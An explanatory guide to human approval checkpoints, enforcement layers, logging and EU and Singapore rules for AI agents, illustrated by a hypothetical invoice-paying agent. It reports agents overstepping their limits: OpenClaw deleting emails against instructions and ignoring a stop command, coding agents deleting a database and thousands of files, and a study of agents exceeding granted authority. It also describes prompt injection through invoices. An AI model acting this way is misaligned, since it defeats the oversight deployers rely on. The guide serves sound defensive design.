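# Human checkpoints and audit requirements for autonomous AI agent workflows

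## What agent workflows, checkpoints and audit trails are

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, while an agent can read the invoice, look up the matching order, pay the supplier and update the accounts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that there is no consensus on a definition. EU law does not define agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the AI Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them.

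A workflow is the whole sequence of steps that completes a piece of work, and an agent is usually one part of it, alongside ordinary software and people. A checkpoint is a point at which the workflow must stop until an authorised person, the approver, decides whether it can continue. An audit record describes one action or decision. The audit trail is the ordered collection of these records, which someone can later use to reconstruct the workflow.

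The organisation that uses an agent in its own work is the deployer, and the company that supplies the language model is the model provider. The EU AI Act instead uses "provider" for whoever places an AI system on the market. Deployers like agents because nobody has to watch every step, but this also means they have to decide in advance where a person can stop the work and what evidence will remain.

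### An agent that pays invoices

In a hypothetical company, an agent handles 400 supplier invoices a day. Of these, 380 are for less than €5,000, 18 are for €5,000 to €50,000, and 2 are for more. Ten of the 380 small invoices list a different bank account from the one on file. So does one of the 18, an invoice for €48,000.

New account details on an invoice may mean that the supplier has changed banks or that a fraudster is posing as the supplier, and the invoice can look identical in both cases. The €48,000 invoice is a useful example because paying it is the agent's job and only the account number is unusual.

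### From proposal to action

In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, Anthropic states that the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a request, and other software acts on it. For the €48,000 invoice the cycle runs like this:

1. The company's application sends the model the task and a list of tools, each with a description of the inputs it takes. One tool looks up orders, another makes payments.
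2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs: pay this supplier, €48,000, to this account.
3. The application reads the request and runs the payment code.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, which then requests another action or finishes.

A single invoice may take several turns of this loop because the agent has to read the invoice and find the order before it proposes a payment. The model receives only each tool's description and results, not its code. The payment is only a request between steps 2 and 3, so a deployer can still refuse it without having to reverse anything.

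Some tools give the deployer no gap in which to check an action before it runs. Anthropic runs web searches, web page retrieval and some code execution on its own servers, and usually informs the deployer's application of an action only once it is complete. That may be tolerable for looking up a supplier's address, but a deployer who wants a checkpoint on payments needs the payment tool to run in its own software.

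### Where the enforcement layer sits

An enforcement layer is software outside the model that allows, blocks or holds the actions an agent requests. *ActGov* (2026) describes one that sits between the model and the tools and intercepts each proposed call before it runs. The call goes through only if it falls within the minimum permissions for the task and breaks none of the security rules. *Agentao* (2026) expresses a similar check as a function:

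decision(tool, inputs, current state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

"Prompt" here means asking a person, so this outcome creates a checkpoint. The inputs matter as much as the tool. A rule can distinguish a €90 stationery bill from the €48,000 invoice by checking the amount and comparing the account number with the supplier's file, but not by checking the tool's name alone.

Designers disagree about how often to involve a person. *Sapien* (2026) presents a system that sends each refusal back to the agent so it can correct itself, on the grounds that asking the user shifts the burden of enforcement onto a human. This suits the calls *Sapien* targets, which clearly fall outside what the user wanted. It helps less with the €48,000 invoice, where the right answer may depend on a phone call to the supplier.

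*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes an agent that acts by writing code. The software scans the code for sensitive operations before running it, and if it finds one, the agent waits for approval. But the deployer can make that approval automatic, so a vendor's claim that its product has an approval step does not show that a person gives the approval.

An instruction in the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, cannot enforce a limit on an agent. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to a real email account and told it to suggest deletions but take no action until told to. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction appears to have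 been lost when the software compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent then started deleting emails. A block on deletions in the email tool itself would have worked regardless of how much text the model had to process.

Yue's case is only one example. SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, who found that in 19.2% of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had granted. IMDA accordingly advises deployers to enforce human approval through system-level controls where possible.

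Even a good enforcement layer controls only the calls that pass through it. If the invoice agent can also use a web browser that is logged in to the company's bank, it can move money there without going through the checkpoint on the payment tool.

### Approval, interruption and review

A person can be involved before an action, during a run of actions, or afterwards. People call all three "human oversight", although they protect against quite different risks.

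A checkpoint provides **approval before an action**. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research systems and commercial products, identifies this as the only category of safeguard that pauses the agent for a human decision. It can prevent the harm altogether. If the approver rejects the €48,000 payment, for example, the money is never sent.

The checkpoint fails if the approver says yes to a bad payment. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a usually reliable machine proposes, makes this more likely. Some products, including ChatGPT Actions, also tie the approval to the general tool rather than the literal command, so someone who has agreed to "make a payment" may not have checked the account number. Nor does the checkpoint stop actions that don't require approval. If the company requires approval only for payments of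 €5,000 or more, the ten small invoices with new bank details are paid without one.

**Monitoring with the power to interrupt** lets the agent run while a person or program watches, ready to halt it. This can cut short a series of mistakes. Suppose the agent is paying the ten small invoices one after another, and an alarm stops it after the third payment to a new account number. The alarm prevents the other seven payments, but the first three have already gone out.

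Agents act fast, which limits how much a person can save by interrupting them. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor deleted the database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code, another coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. I doubt anyone could read an alert, understand it and find the stop button in nine seconds.

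Interruption has to be automatic for actions that quick, and IMDA suggests alerts that halt the agent until a reviewer can assess what happened.

The interruption also has to reach the agent. Yue told OpenClaw to stop, but it kept going. Yue could not halt it from the phone and had to run to the computer where it was working. A stop control that cuts off the agent's access to its tools does not depend on the model following an instruction to stop.

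**Review afterwards** comes too late to stop the action under review. If a reviewer calls the supplier the next morning and learns that its bank details never changed, the company has discovered the fraud but may not be able to recover the €48,000. Deployers still use review to find out when a rule is too loose, and it may be enough where mistakes are easy to reverse.

An audit can be no better than the audit trail it relies on. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) call auditing "inherently post-hoc" and write that ordinary logs typically show that a payment took place without linking it to anyone's intent or approval. They add that an agent's records of its own behaviour can be useful, but cannot by themselves give an outsider proof that holds up if someone denies what happened.

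Deployers can combine these forms. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps and can intervene at other times, gives approval only at critical steps or failures, or only observes, with a possible audit later.

### The documents that set requirements

Anyone who has to apply rules on checkpoints and audit trails will meet documents of very unequal force.

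| Kind of document | Who issues it | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | It binds everyone within its scope |
| Official guidance | A public authority | Usually persuasion; it shows what the authority expects or how it reads the law |
| Formal standard | A recognised standards body | A law or contract that refers to it |
| Internet-Draft | Anyone who submits one | Agreement among those who choose to use it |
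| Company specification | A company or group of companies | A contract, or the need to work with other products |
| Certification scheme | An organisation that sets rules for assessment | A buyer or law that demands the certificate |

The EU AI Act is a law, while Singapore's framework and the European Commission's explanation of how the Act applies to agents are guidance. The Commission describes its explanation as preliminary.

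A formal standard needs consensus and the approval of a recognised body. Even then, the standard itself does not oblige anyone to follow it, according to the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), the two international bodies that jointly publish many such standards. An ISO or IEC "Technical Specification" is a document that has not become a full standard, perhaps because the subject is still developing or the document lacked support. A "Technical Report" is not allowed to contain requirements.

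The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, states in *Internet-Drafts* that these documents "have no formal status" and that anyone can write one. They are easy to overrate because they carry the IETF's name. They gain standing if, for instance, a working group adopts them or the IETF approves them for its RFC series. The audit proposal by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual draft dated 7 September 2026, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it.

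A certificate means that an assessor checked a product or an organisation against a set of requirements. It offers a buyer no assurance beyond what those requirements cover, so the buyer needs to read them as well as the certificate.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Within a document, the force of a sentence often hangs on one verb. A normative requirement is a statement that an implementation must satisfy in order to conform. Bradner (1997), in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, set out the vocabulary for IETF documents:

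- **MUST**, or SHALL, marks an absolute requirement.
- **SHOULD** marks something an implementer may leave out for valid reasons, after understanding and weighing the full implications.
- **MAY** marks something truly optional.

Barry Leiba's 2017 amendment clarifies that the words carry these meanings only in capitals, and that a text can set requirements without using them. ISO and IEC standards follow a different convention, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, while "must" refers to an outside constraint such as a law. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) describe a requirement as binding, with no deviation permissible, and urge standards committees to decide clearly whether each requirement is necessary.

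The Model Context Protocol, a specification that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tools, requires some safeguards and only recommends others. Under the version of 28 July 2026, the software that offers a tool MUST validate its inputs and implement access controls. A human SHOULD be able to deny tool calls, and there SHOULD be confirmation prompts for sensitive operations and logs for audit purposes. The invoice agent could therefore pay all 400 invoices without asking anyone, keep no log, and still conform, provided its developers had weighed their reasons, which Bradner's definition does not require them to write down.

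A deployer that wants more can put it in a contract, for example by requiring that a human be able to deny a payment. The wording then has to be testable. ISO/IEC allow only requirements that someone can objectively verify, which rules out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and would also rule out "adequate human oversight of payments". An assessor could verify the requirement "The payment system shall hold every transfer to a new bank account until an approver accepts it" by submitting an invoice with a new account number and checking whether the money moves.

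## What laws and official guidance require

The EU AI Act's binding rules on logging and human oversight apply only to AI systems it classes as high-risk, and they do not start until December 2027. The invoice agent probably falls outside them, but a deployer still needs to know which systems they cover, because modestly extending an agent's job can bring it under the rules. The Act does not require a person to approve every action, which is one of the duties people mistakenly read into it.

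### When the EU rules start

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amendment from the European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems with a use that appears in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
- **2 August 2028** for systems that form part of products already subject to the EU product laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

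The lawmakers explained that technical standards were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems.

Under the amended Article 111, available on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, a high-risk system in use before the rules start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

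How long this would protect an agent is unclear because developers change agents often. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, takes a significant change to mean a substantial modification. The Act defines that as a change that was not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An agent that predates the rules may never have had this assessment, so a company that swaps in a new model may have no assessment to compare the change with.

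### When an agent counts as high-risk

The European Commission explains that the EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, so they face the same test as other AI systems. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, and need a third-party assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. The second covers systems with a use listed in Annex III.

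Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary. The trade association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) that the credit category concerns the creditworthiness of natural persons. An agent that checks whether a self-employed designer is creditworthy could therefore be high-risk, while the same check on a limited company would not be. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose little risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

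Classification depends on the purpose that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Under the draft guidelines, if a vendor presents a general office agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent's purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding recruitment uses in the terms of service will not help if the vendor's examples show the agent sorting job applications.

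A company cannot avoid high-risk classification under the EU AI Act by splitting the work between several agents. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that agents supplying data to a decision-making system count as part of that system. If one agent reads CVs, another checks references and a third ranks the candidates, all three form one high-risk system. The law firm Arthur Cox likewise reports that the principle covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

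Adding a human checkpoint also does not change a system's high-risk classification. According to another summary on Mondaq, the Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. A recruitment agent is still high-risk if a manager approves every rejection letter, although that approval may help the company comply with the oversight rules.

The company also has to work out whether it is a provider, a deployer or both. The Act's definition of a provider includes an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name (reproduced in the annotations to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*). Putting a system into service includes using it in-house, so a company that builds its own high-risk agent has the duties of both provider and deployer. Under Article 25, a company that buys an ordinary agent and gives it a high-risk job can also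 become its provider.

These guidelines are not final. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. Even after adoption they will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still follow them, so a company that departs from them should be ready to explain why.

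### Article 12: automatic logging

The Commission publishes the Act online article by article. *Article 12* states that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs have to cover events that are relevant for:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market
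- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

The article sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems must work out which events to log for the three purposes.

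Many features of audit products go beyond what Article 12 requires. The article does not mention hash chains (records that each carry a short digital fingerprint of the one before), digital signatures or a record of the model's reasoning. A deployer may have good reasons to buy these features, but a vendor is wrong to present them as requirements of the article.

The article requires logs that make the system traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. An agent can do harm with any one of its tool calls, and a log that records only "task completed" would hardly help anyone identify a risky situation. The provider of a high-risk agent will therefore probably need to record individual calls.

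The logs required by Article 12 may omit human approvals. The article concerns events that the system can record automatically, and an approval given by phone or email may leave no trace in the log. Except for biometric identification, the article doesn't expressly require the log to show who approved what. A deployer that wants that record has to specify it.

### Article 14: human oversight

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build the safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

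- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve every action. An agent could take thousands of steps without approval and still comply, as long as people could monitor, override and stop it, and this oversight was enough for the risk involved.

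Article 14 contains one true checkpoint. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, the deployer cannot act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. Lawmakers wrote this checkpoint into the Act explicitly and wrote no others, which is a good reason not to read a general duty of approval into the rest of the article.

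Article 14 arguably sometimes requires more checkpoints for agents than it names. The power to disregard or reverse an output suits software that makes recommendations, because a recruiter can ignore a bad score. But an agent's output may be an action. A recruiter can't disregard a rejection letter the agent has already sent, and a permanently deleted file may be impossible to recover. Article 14 also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". An authority could conclude that only approval in advance is effective oversight for irreversible actions by a high-risk agent.

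Nobody will know whether authorities accept this argument until they start enforcing the article or the Commission publishes guidance on it. The amended Article 96 provides for guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, and the Commission's draft guidelines on classification leave these requirements to later documents. In the meantime, the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. A checkpoint before irreversible actions is prudent for a high-risk agent, but a contract should not cite Article 14 as the source of a duty to approve every action.

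The "safe state" requirement deserves more attention than the stop button. If someone stops a recruitment agent after it has marked 200 candidates as rejected but before it has written to any of them, the database is wrong and nobody outside the company knows. The provider has to work out where the agent can stop without leaving errors like this, or how someone can correct them.

On automation bias, the article requires only that the provider enable overseers to remain aware of it. A warning and a training session might meet this requirement, even if the overseers then accepted everything the agent proposed. The article doesn't limit how many decisions one person can handle or require a test of whether that person catches mistakes.

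### Articles 19 and 26: keeping logs and choosing people

Article 19 (reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal) requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

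Companies must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which may be longer than six months. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, a company that deleted its logs after six may be unable to explain the decision. A company using a recruitment agent should therefore keep the agent's logs for at least as long as applicants have to bring a claim.

The words "under their control" also create a problem when an agent runs on a vendor's servers, because the vendor may hold the entire log and leave the deployer with nothing to keep. A deployer that wants to investigate its own incidents should get the vendor to agree to provide the logs in a form the deployer can read.

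Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office can order the companies it supervises to keep all the data and documents it needs to assess compliance. Orrick explains that the office has sole authority over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The office will usually supervise an agent that a model provider sells under its own name, but if another company builds an agent on the same model, a national authority will usually supervise it.

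Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies assume an organisational chart is enough to show this. A chart cannot show whether the people assigned understand the agent's typical errors, and it may not show whether they have the authority to act. For example, a junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to overrule the agent cannot really oversee it.

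The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and does not prescribe a qualification, a number of overseers or a response time. But a deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider immediately and then the authorities. Deployers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and inform people when such a system makes or assists with decisions about them.

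### The standards that should fill in the detail

The Act's wording is general because lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the detail. Article 40 gives providers an incentive to follow harmonised European standards. If a system complies with one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

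The main standard to follow for logging and human oversight is prEN 18229-1, but it is still a draft, as "pr" indicates, and a draft does not create a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 24970, a separate international project on logging by AI systems, could help a developer decide what to log. Its publication by ISO and IEC would not create the presumption either, unless the EU adopted the standard and cited it.

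In July 2026 the EU's lawmakers still described the preparation of standards as delayed. According to Orrick, they now also require the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that manufacturers can follow a single set. A buyer who cites prEN 18229-1 in a contract while it is still a draft should specify the version, since a later draft may contain different requirements.

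### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's framework has no legal force, but it deals with agents directly and goes into much more detail about checkpoints. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. It has four areas:

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** Choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's tools, data and permissions before it starts work.
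2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** Decide who is responsible for what, and design oversight that people can carry out.
3. **Implement technical controls and processes.** Test the agent, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards.
4. **Enable end-user responsibility.** Explain to users what the agent can do, and train staff so that they can still do the work if it fails.

In the second area, IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments. It also suggests approval when the agent behaves unusually, and lets users add their own limits, such as on purchase size.

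The list is better read as a set of candidates for approval, from which the deployer has to choose. Read literally, it would require a person to review all 400 of the invoice agent's daily payments, which IMDA is very unlikely to intend. Elsewhere, IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, and it warns that continuous oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale and can lead to alert fatigue.

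IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear, without overwhelming the approver with raw logs. It suggests that letting the person edit a complex plan may be better than offering only yes or no, and that the deployer can require a written justification for a high-risk action. If the approver is unreachable, or the agent attempts something no approval policy covers, the system should refuse the action by default. Article 14 has no equivalent rule on default refusal.

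IMDA differs most from the EU text in wanting organisations to audit the overseers regularly. It suggests measuring how often people reject or change what the agent proposes and how long they take to decide, because few rejections or very quick decisions can indicate rubber-stamping. It also suggests looking for individual approvers whose decisions differ sharply from the rest. These figures need careful interpretation, since an approver will also reject very little when the agent makes few mistakes. An auditor can still examine them, whereas awareness of automation bias leaves almost no evidence.

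IMDA advises that, after launch, deployers prioritize monitoring high-risk activities, including database updates and financial transactions. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review. Nobody should be able to delete failure records, which is a stronger rule than anything in Article 12. Deployers should also review changes to the agent in proportion to their risk. A small prompt edit may need only a light check, but a new model may need a full review.

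Two of the framework's case studies describe how organisations have tried to reduce the number of approvals. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on low-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. It later let users run the agents in sandboxes (sealed-off environments), where some commands need no approval, partly to reduce the mental load on approvers.

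Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and sets a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware then blocks and logs anything outside those limits. One human decision covers a month of salaries. This method would suit the invoice agent less well, because a payment of €48,000 to a fraudster's account could fall under a monthly ceiling.

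### The United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance but does not regulate how companies use AI. Its drafts, including AI 300-1 and AI 200-2, bind a private company only if a contract or another rule adopts them.

Some older US law applies to payments whether a person or an agent makes them. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to maintain internal accounting controls. These controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". General authorisation can be a policy that covers a whole class of payments, so the law does not require a person to approve each invoice. But management must first decide what the agent may pay, and the company needs controls that keep the agent within those limits.

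### Which duties reach the invoice agent

Paying suppliers is not an Annex III use. The agent is also not a safety component, since the July amendment clarifies that this term excludes systems used solely for automation or efficiency. The Act does not classify systems by the amount of money they handle, so it would not require a checkpoint for either the €48,000 invoice or a €5 million one.

The position changes if the company gives the agent a second job. Suppose it also decides which freelancers are creditworthy enough to receive payment in advance:

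| Requirement | Agent that only pays invoices | Agent that also assesses freelancers' credit |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI (Article 4) | Applies now | Applies now |
| Transparency towards people who deal with the agent (Article 50) | Applies now if the agent is meant to contact people | Applies now if the agent is meant to contact people |
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Does not apply | Probably from 2 December 2027 |
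| Ability to oversee, override and stop (Article 14) | Does not apply | Probably from 2 December 2027 |
| Verification by two people (Article 14) | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Does not apply | Probably from 2 December 2027 |
| Competent overseers with authority (Article 26) | Does not apply | Probably from 2 December 2027 |
| Approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions (Singapore) | Voluntary | Voluntary |

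If the company put the second agent into service before December 2027, the exemption for older systems could delay the high-risk duties further.

The first two rows are easy to overlook because they don't depend on high-risk status. Since the July amendment, the AI literacy duty no longer requires companies to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support their learning. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They would matter if the agent were designed to email suppliers about their new bank details, because the suppliers' staff may need to know that they are corresponding with a machine.

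The audits that IMDA recommends could bring a company under the EU's rules for high-risk AI. The employment category in Annex III includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the company bought an AI tool to judge how well each approver was doing, that tool could be high-risk even though the invoice agent is not. A count of rejections in a spreadsheet would not be high-risk, because it is not an AI system.

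The company should therefore record why it considers the agent not to be high-risk. IAPP warns that most teams have opinions on classification, but few have a written and approved decision. One page would be enough for the invoice agent, as long as someone must revisit it whenever the agent gets a new task.

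## Choosing which actions need human approval

The EU AI Act does not require a checkpoint on the invoice agent's payments, so the company has to decide which ones a person must approve. Too few checkpoints let costly mistakes through, while too many take up staff time and encourage people to approve without reading. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the right balance an unresolved research question. A company can still make a reasonable choice by listing the agent's actions, rating them and working out how long the reviews would take.

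### Sorting actions into four groups

The list should cover everything the agent's tools and permissions let it do, including actions nobody intends. Someone who knows the systems has to check the list, because a tool's description may not reveal all its effects. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools by name, description and input format, then simulated a ban on each type of action. The bans failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

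The company then rates each action on four points:

- harm: how bad a mistake would be
- reversibility: whether someone could undo it before it does damage
- scope: how many records, people or systems it affects
- uncertainty: whether information is missing or contradictory

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses only reversibility and impact to decide which actions need approval. *ANASSA* (2026), an architecture for agents that work with spatial data, also considers uncertainty and conflicting evidence. Facts from the company's systems are a better guide to uncertainty than the agent's confidence. An agent may be fully confident in a well-forged document, but ordinary software can detect that the account number differs from the one on file.

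Adding up the four ratings would be a mistake, because a narrow scope could then cancel out an irreversible harm. It is safer to go through the possible outcomes in order:

1. Forbid the action if the agent doesn't need it for its task, or if a mistake would be too serious to risk even with approval.
2. Hold it for approval if a mistake could do serious harm that nobody can reliably undo, or if there is a specific warning sign.
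3. Let it run and review it later if a mistake would matter, but the company could correct it or accept the loss.
4. Let it run freely if a mistake would do little harm.

If nobody has rated an action, the agent should have to wait for approval. For the invoice agent, the result might look like this:

| Action | Main consideration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or look up an order | Changes nothing | Runs freely |
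| Enter an invoice in the accounts | Staff can correct the entry | Runs, with later review |
| Pay less than €5,000 to the account on file | Hard to recover, but a limited loss | Runs, with later review |
| Pay €5,000 or more | A large loss that is hard to recover | Waits for approval |
| Pay any amount to an account that is not on file | Possible fraud | Waits for approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details on file | Would make later fraudulent payments look normal | Forbidden |
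| Delete payment records or change the approval rules | Would remove evidence or the checkpoint itself | Forbidden |

The ban on changing bank details is easy to overlook, but without it the agent could, by mistake or on an attacker's instructions, copy a fraudster's account number into the supplier file and then pay the invoice as a routine match. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and other agencies, warns that attackers can place malicious instructions in emails that an agent reads. An invoice could carry the same kind of instruction. The agencies are less strict than the table about deleting records. According to TechInformed, they recommend holding requests to delete logs until a person approves them.

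According to IMDA, Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of IT request by the severity of a mistake, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review the request. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now run without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

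The question about realistic review is a useful addition, because a checkpoint doesn't help if the approver lacks the time or knowledge to judge the request. Dayos's rating of access requests as fully reversible is more doubtful, because someone who loses access to a salary database will still know the salaries they saw.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a middle option for medium-risk actions, which is to notify the user and allow a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. The action goes ahead if nobody responds, so this is not a checkpoint, and it would be a poor safeguard for payments unless someone were constantly watching for notifications.

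### Why the inputs matter

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists payments, deletions, external messages and permission changes as actions that always need fresh approval. The rule is simple, but it ignores an action's inputs (also called arguments), so it would hold the €90 stationery bill for approval as well as the €48,000 invoice.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system in which whether agents need approval to change a file depends on where it is. They can change files in the user's own project folders without asking, but need approval to change files elsewhere.

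Yan's experiment shows how a single rule for a broad category of actions can fail. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. The spending category included both an airport ride that the task required and a $25 lounge pass that it did not, so "never" would have blocked the ride and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the pass.

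Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group blocked a share of unrequested activity about 20 percentage points lower than people who reviewed each action individually. Broad categories can't fully explain the result, since participants approved most of the unrequested actions that went through. Yan also compared whole designs, which makes it hard to isolate one cause. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a few general rules will settle the difficult cases.

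Rules can also be too detailed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that overly fine categories become a burden to maintain. The invoice agent can start with two facts that software can check reliably: the amount and whether the account matches the file.

The company still needs to set some limits for the agent as a whole. It has to decide which tools the agent has, how much the agent can pay in a day and when to suspend it, because rules for individual payments can't cover these decisions.

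### Risk tiers for the whole agent

Some frameworks begin by rating the risk of the entire agent. In *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, Aylward (2026) proposes five tiers based on factors such as potential harm, financial impact and the irreversibility of the agent's actions. This version of AIGA, an Internet-Draft from January 2026, expired on 30 July.

| Tier | Examples | Approval |
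|---|---|---|
| T0, minimal | Chatbots, filters | Audit only |
| T1, low | Coding assistants | Asynchronous, 5 seconds |
| T2, medium | Trading bots, vehicles | Asynchronous, 1 second |
| T3, high | Critical infrastructure, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Synchronous, 100 milliseconds |
| T4, restricted | Weaponised systems, export-controlled AGI | Human in the loop |

A synchronous request stops the operation until an answer arrives, while an asynchronous request joins a queue. Aylward describes the table as illustrative and adjustable.

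The T3 entry could easily mislead a buyer. An approval that arrives within 100 milliseconds must come from a machine, because nobody can read and judge a request that fast. In AIGA, a server called the Authority checks the request against a policy and a risk score, then allows it, denies it or defers it to a human. A person decides only the deferred requests, and those answers will take much longer than 100 milliseconds.

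Aylward's note on the table weakens "approval" further by defining the column as the issue of a signed token, which confirms the agent's identity and that it is running in a verified state. An agent could pass that check and still send €48,000 to a fraudster.

The invoice agent would probably belong in T2, alongside trading bots. That tier would require, among other things, certified or otherwise protected hardware and a check-in every five minutes, but it would not determine who approves the €48,000 payment. Although AIGA is built around tiers, it relies on a policy for that decision. One of Aylward's example policies approves transactions of up to $1,000 automatically, sends larger ones to a finance review board and denies all cryptocurrency transactions.

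### Levels of autonomy

Another approach is to classify agents by how much they involve people. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published one such scheme, in which Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

- L1, operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
- L2, collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together.
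- L3, consultant: the agent leads, but asks for the user's advice and preferences.
- L4, approver: the agent involves the user only when it can't continue alone or needs approval for a consequential action.
- L5, observer: the user can watch the agent or shut it down, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A company can require even a very capable agent to ask for approval before every action.

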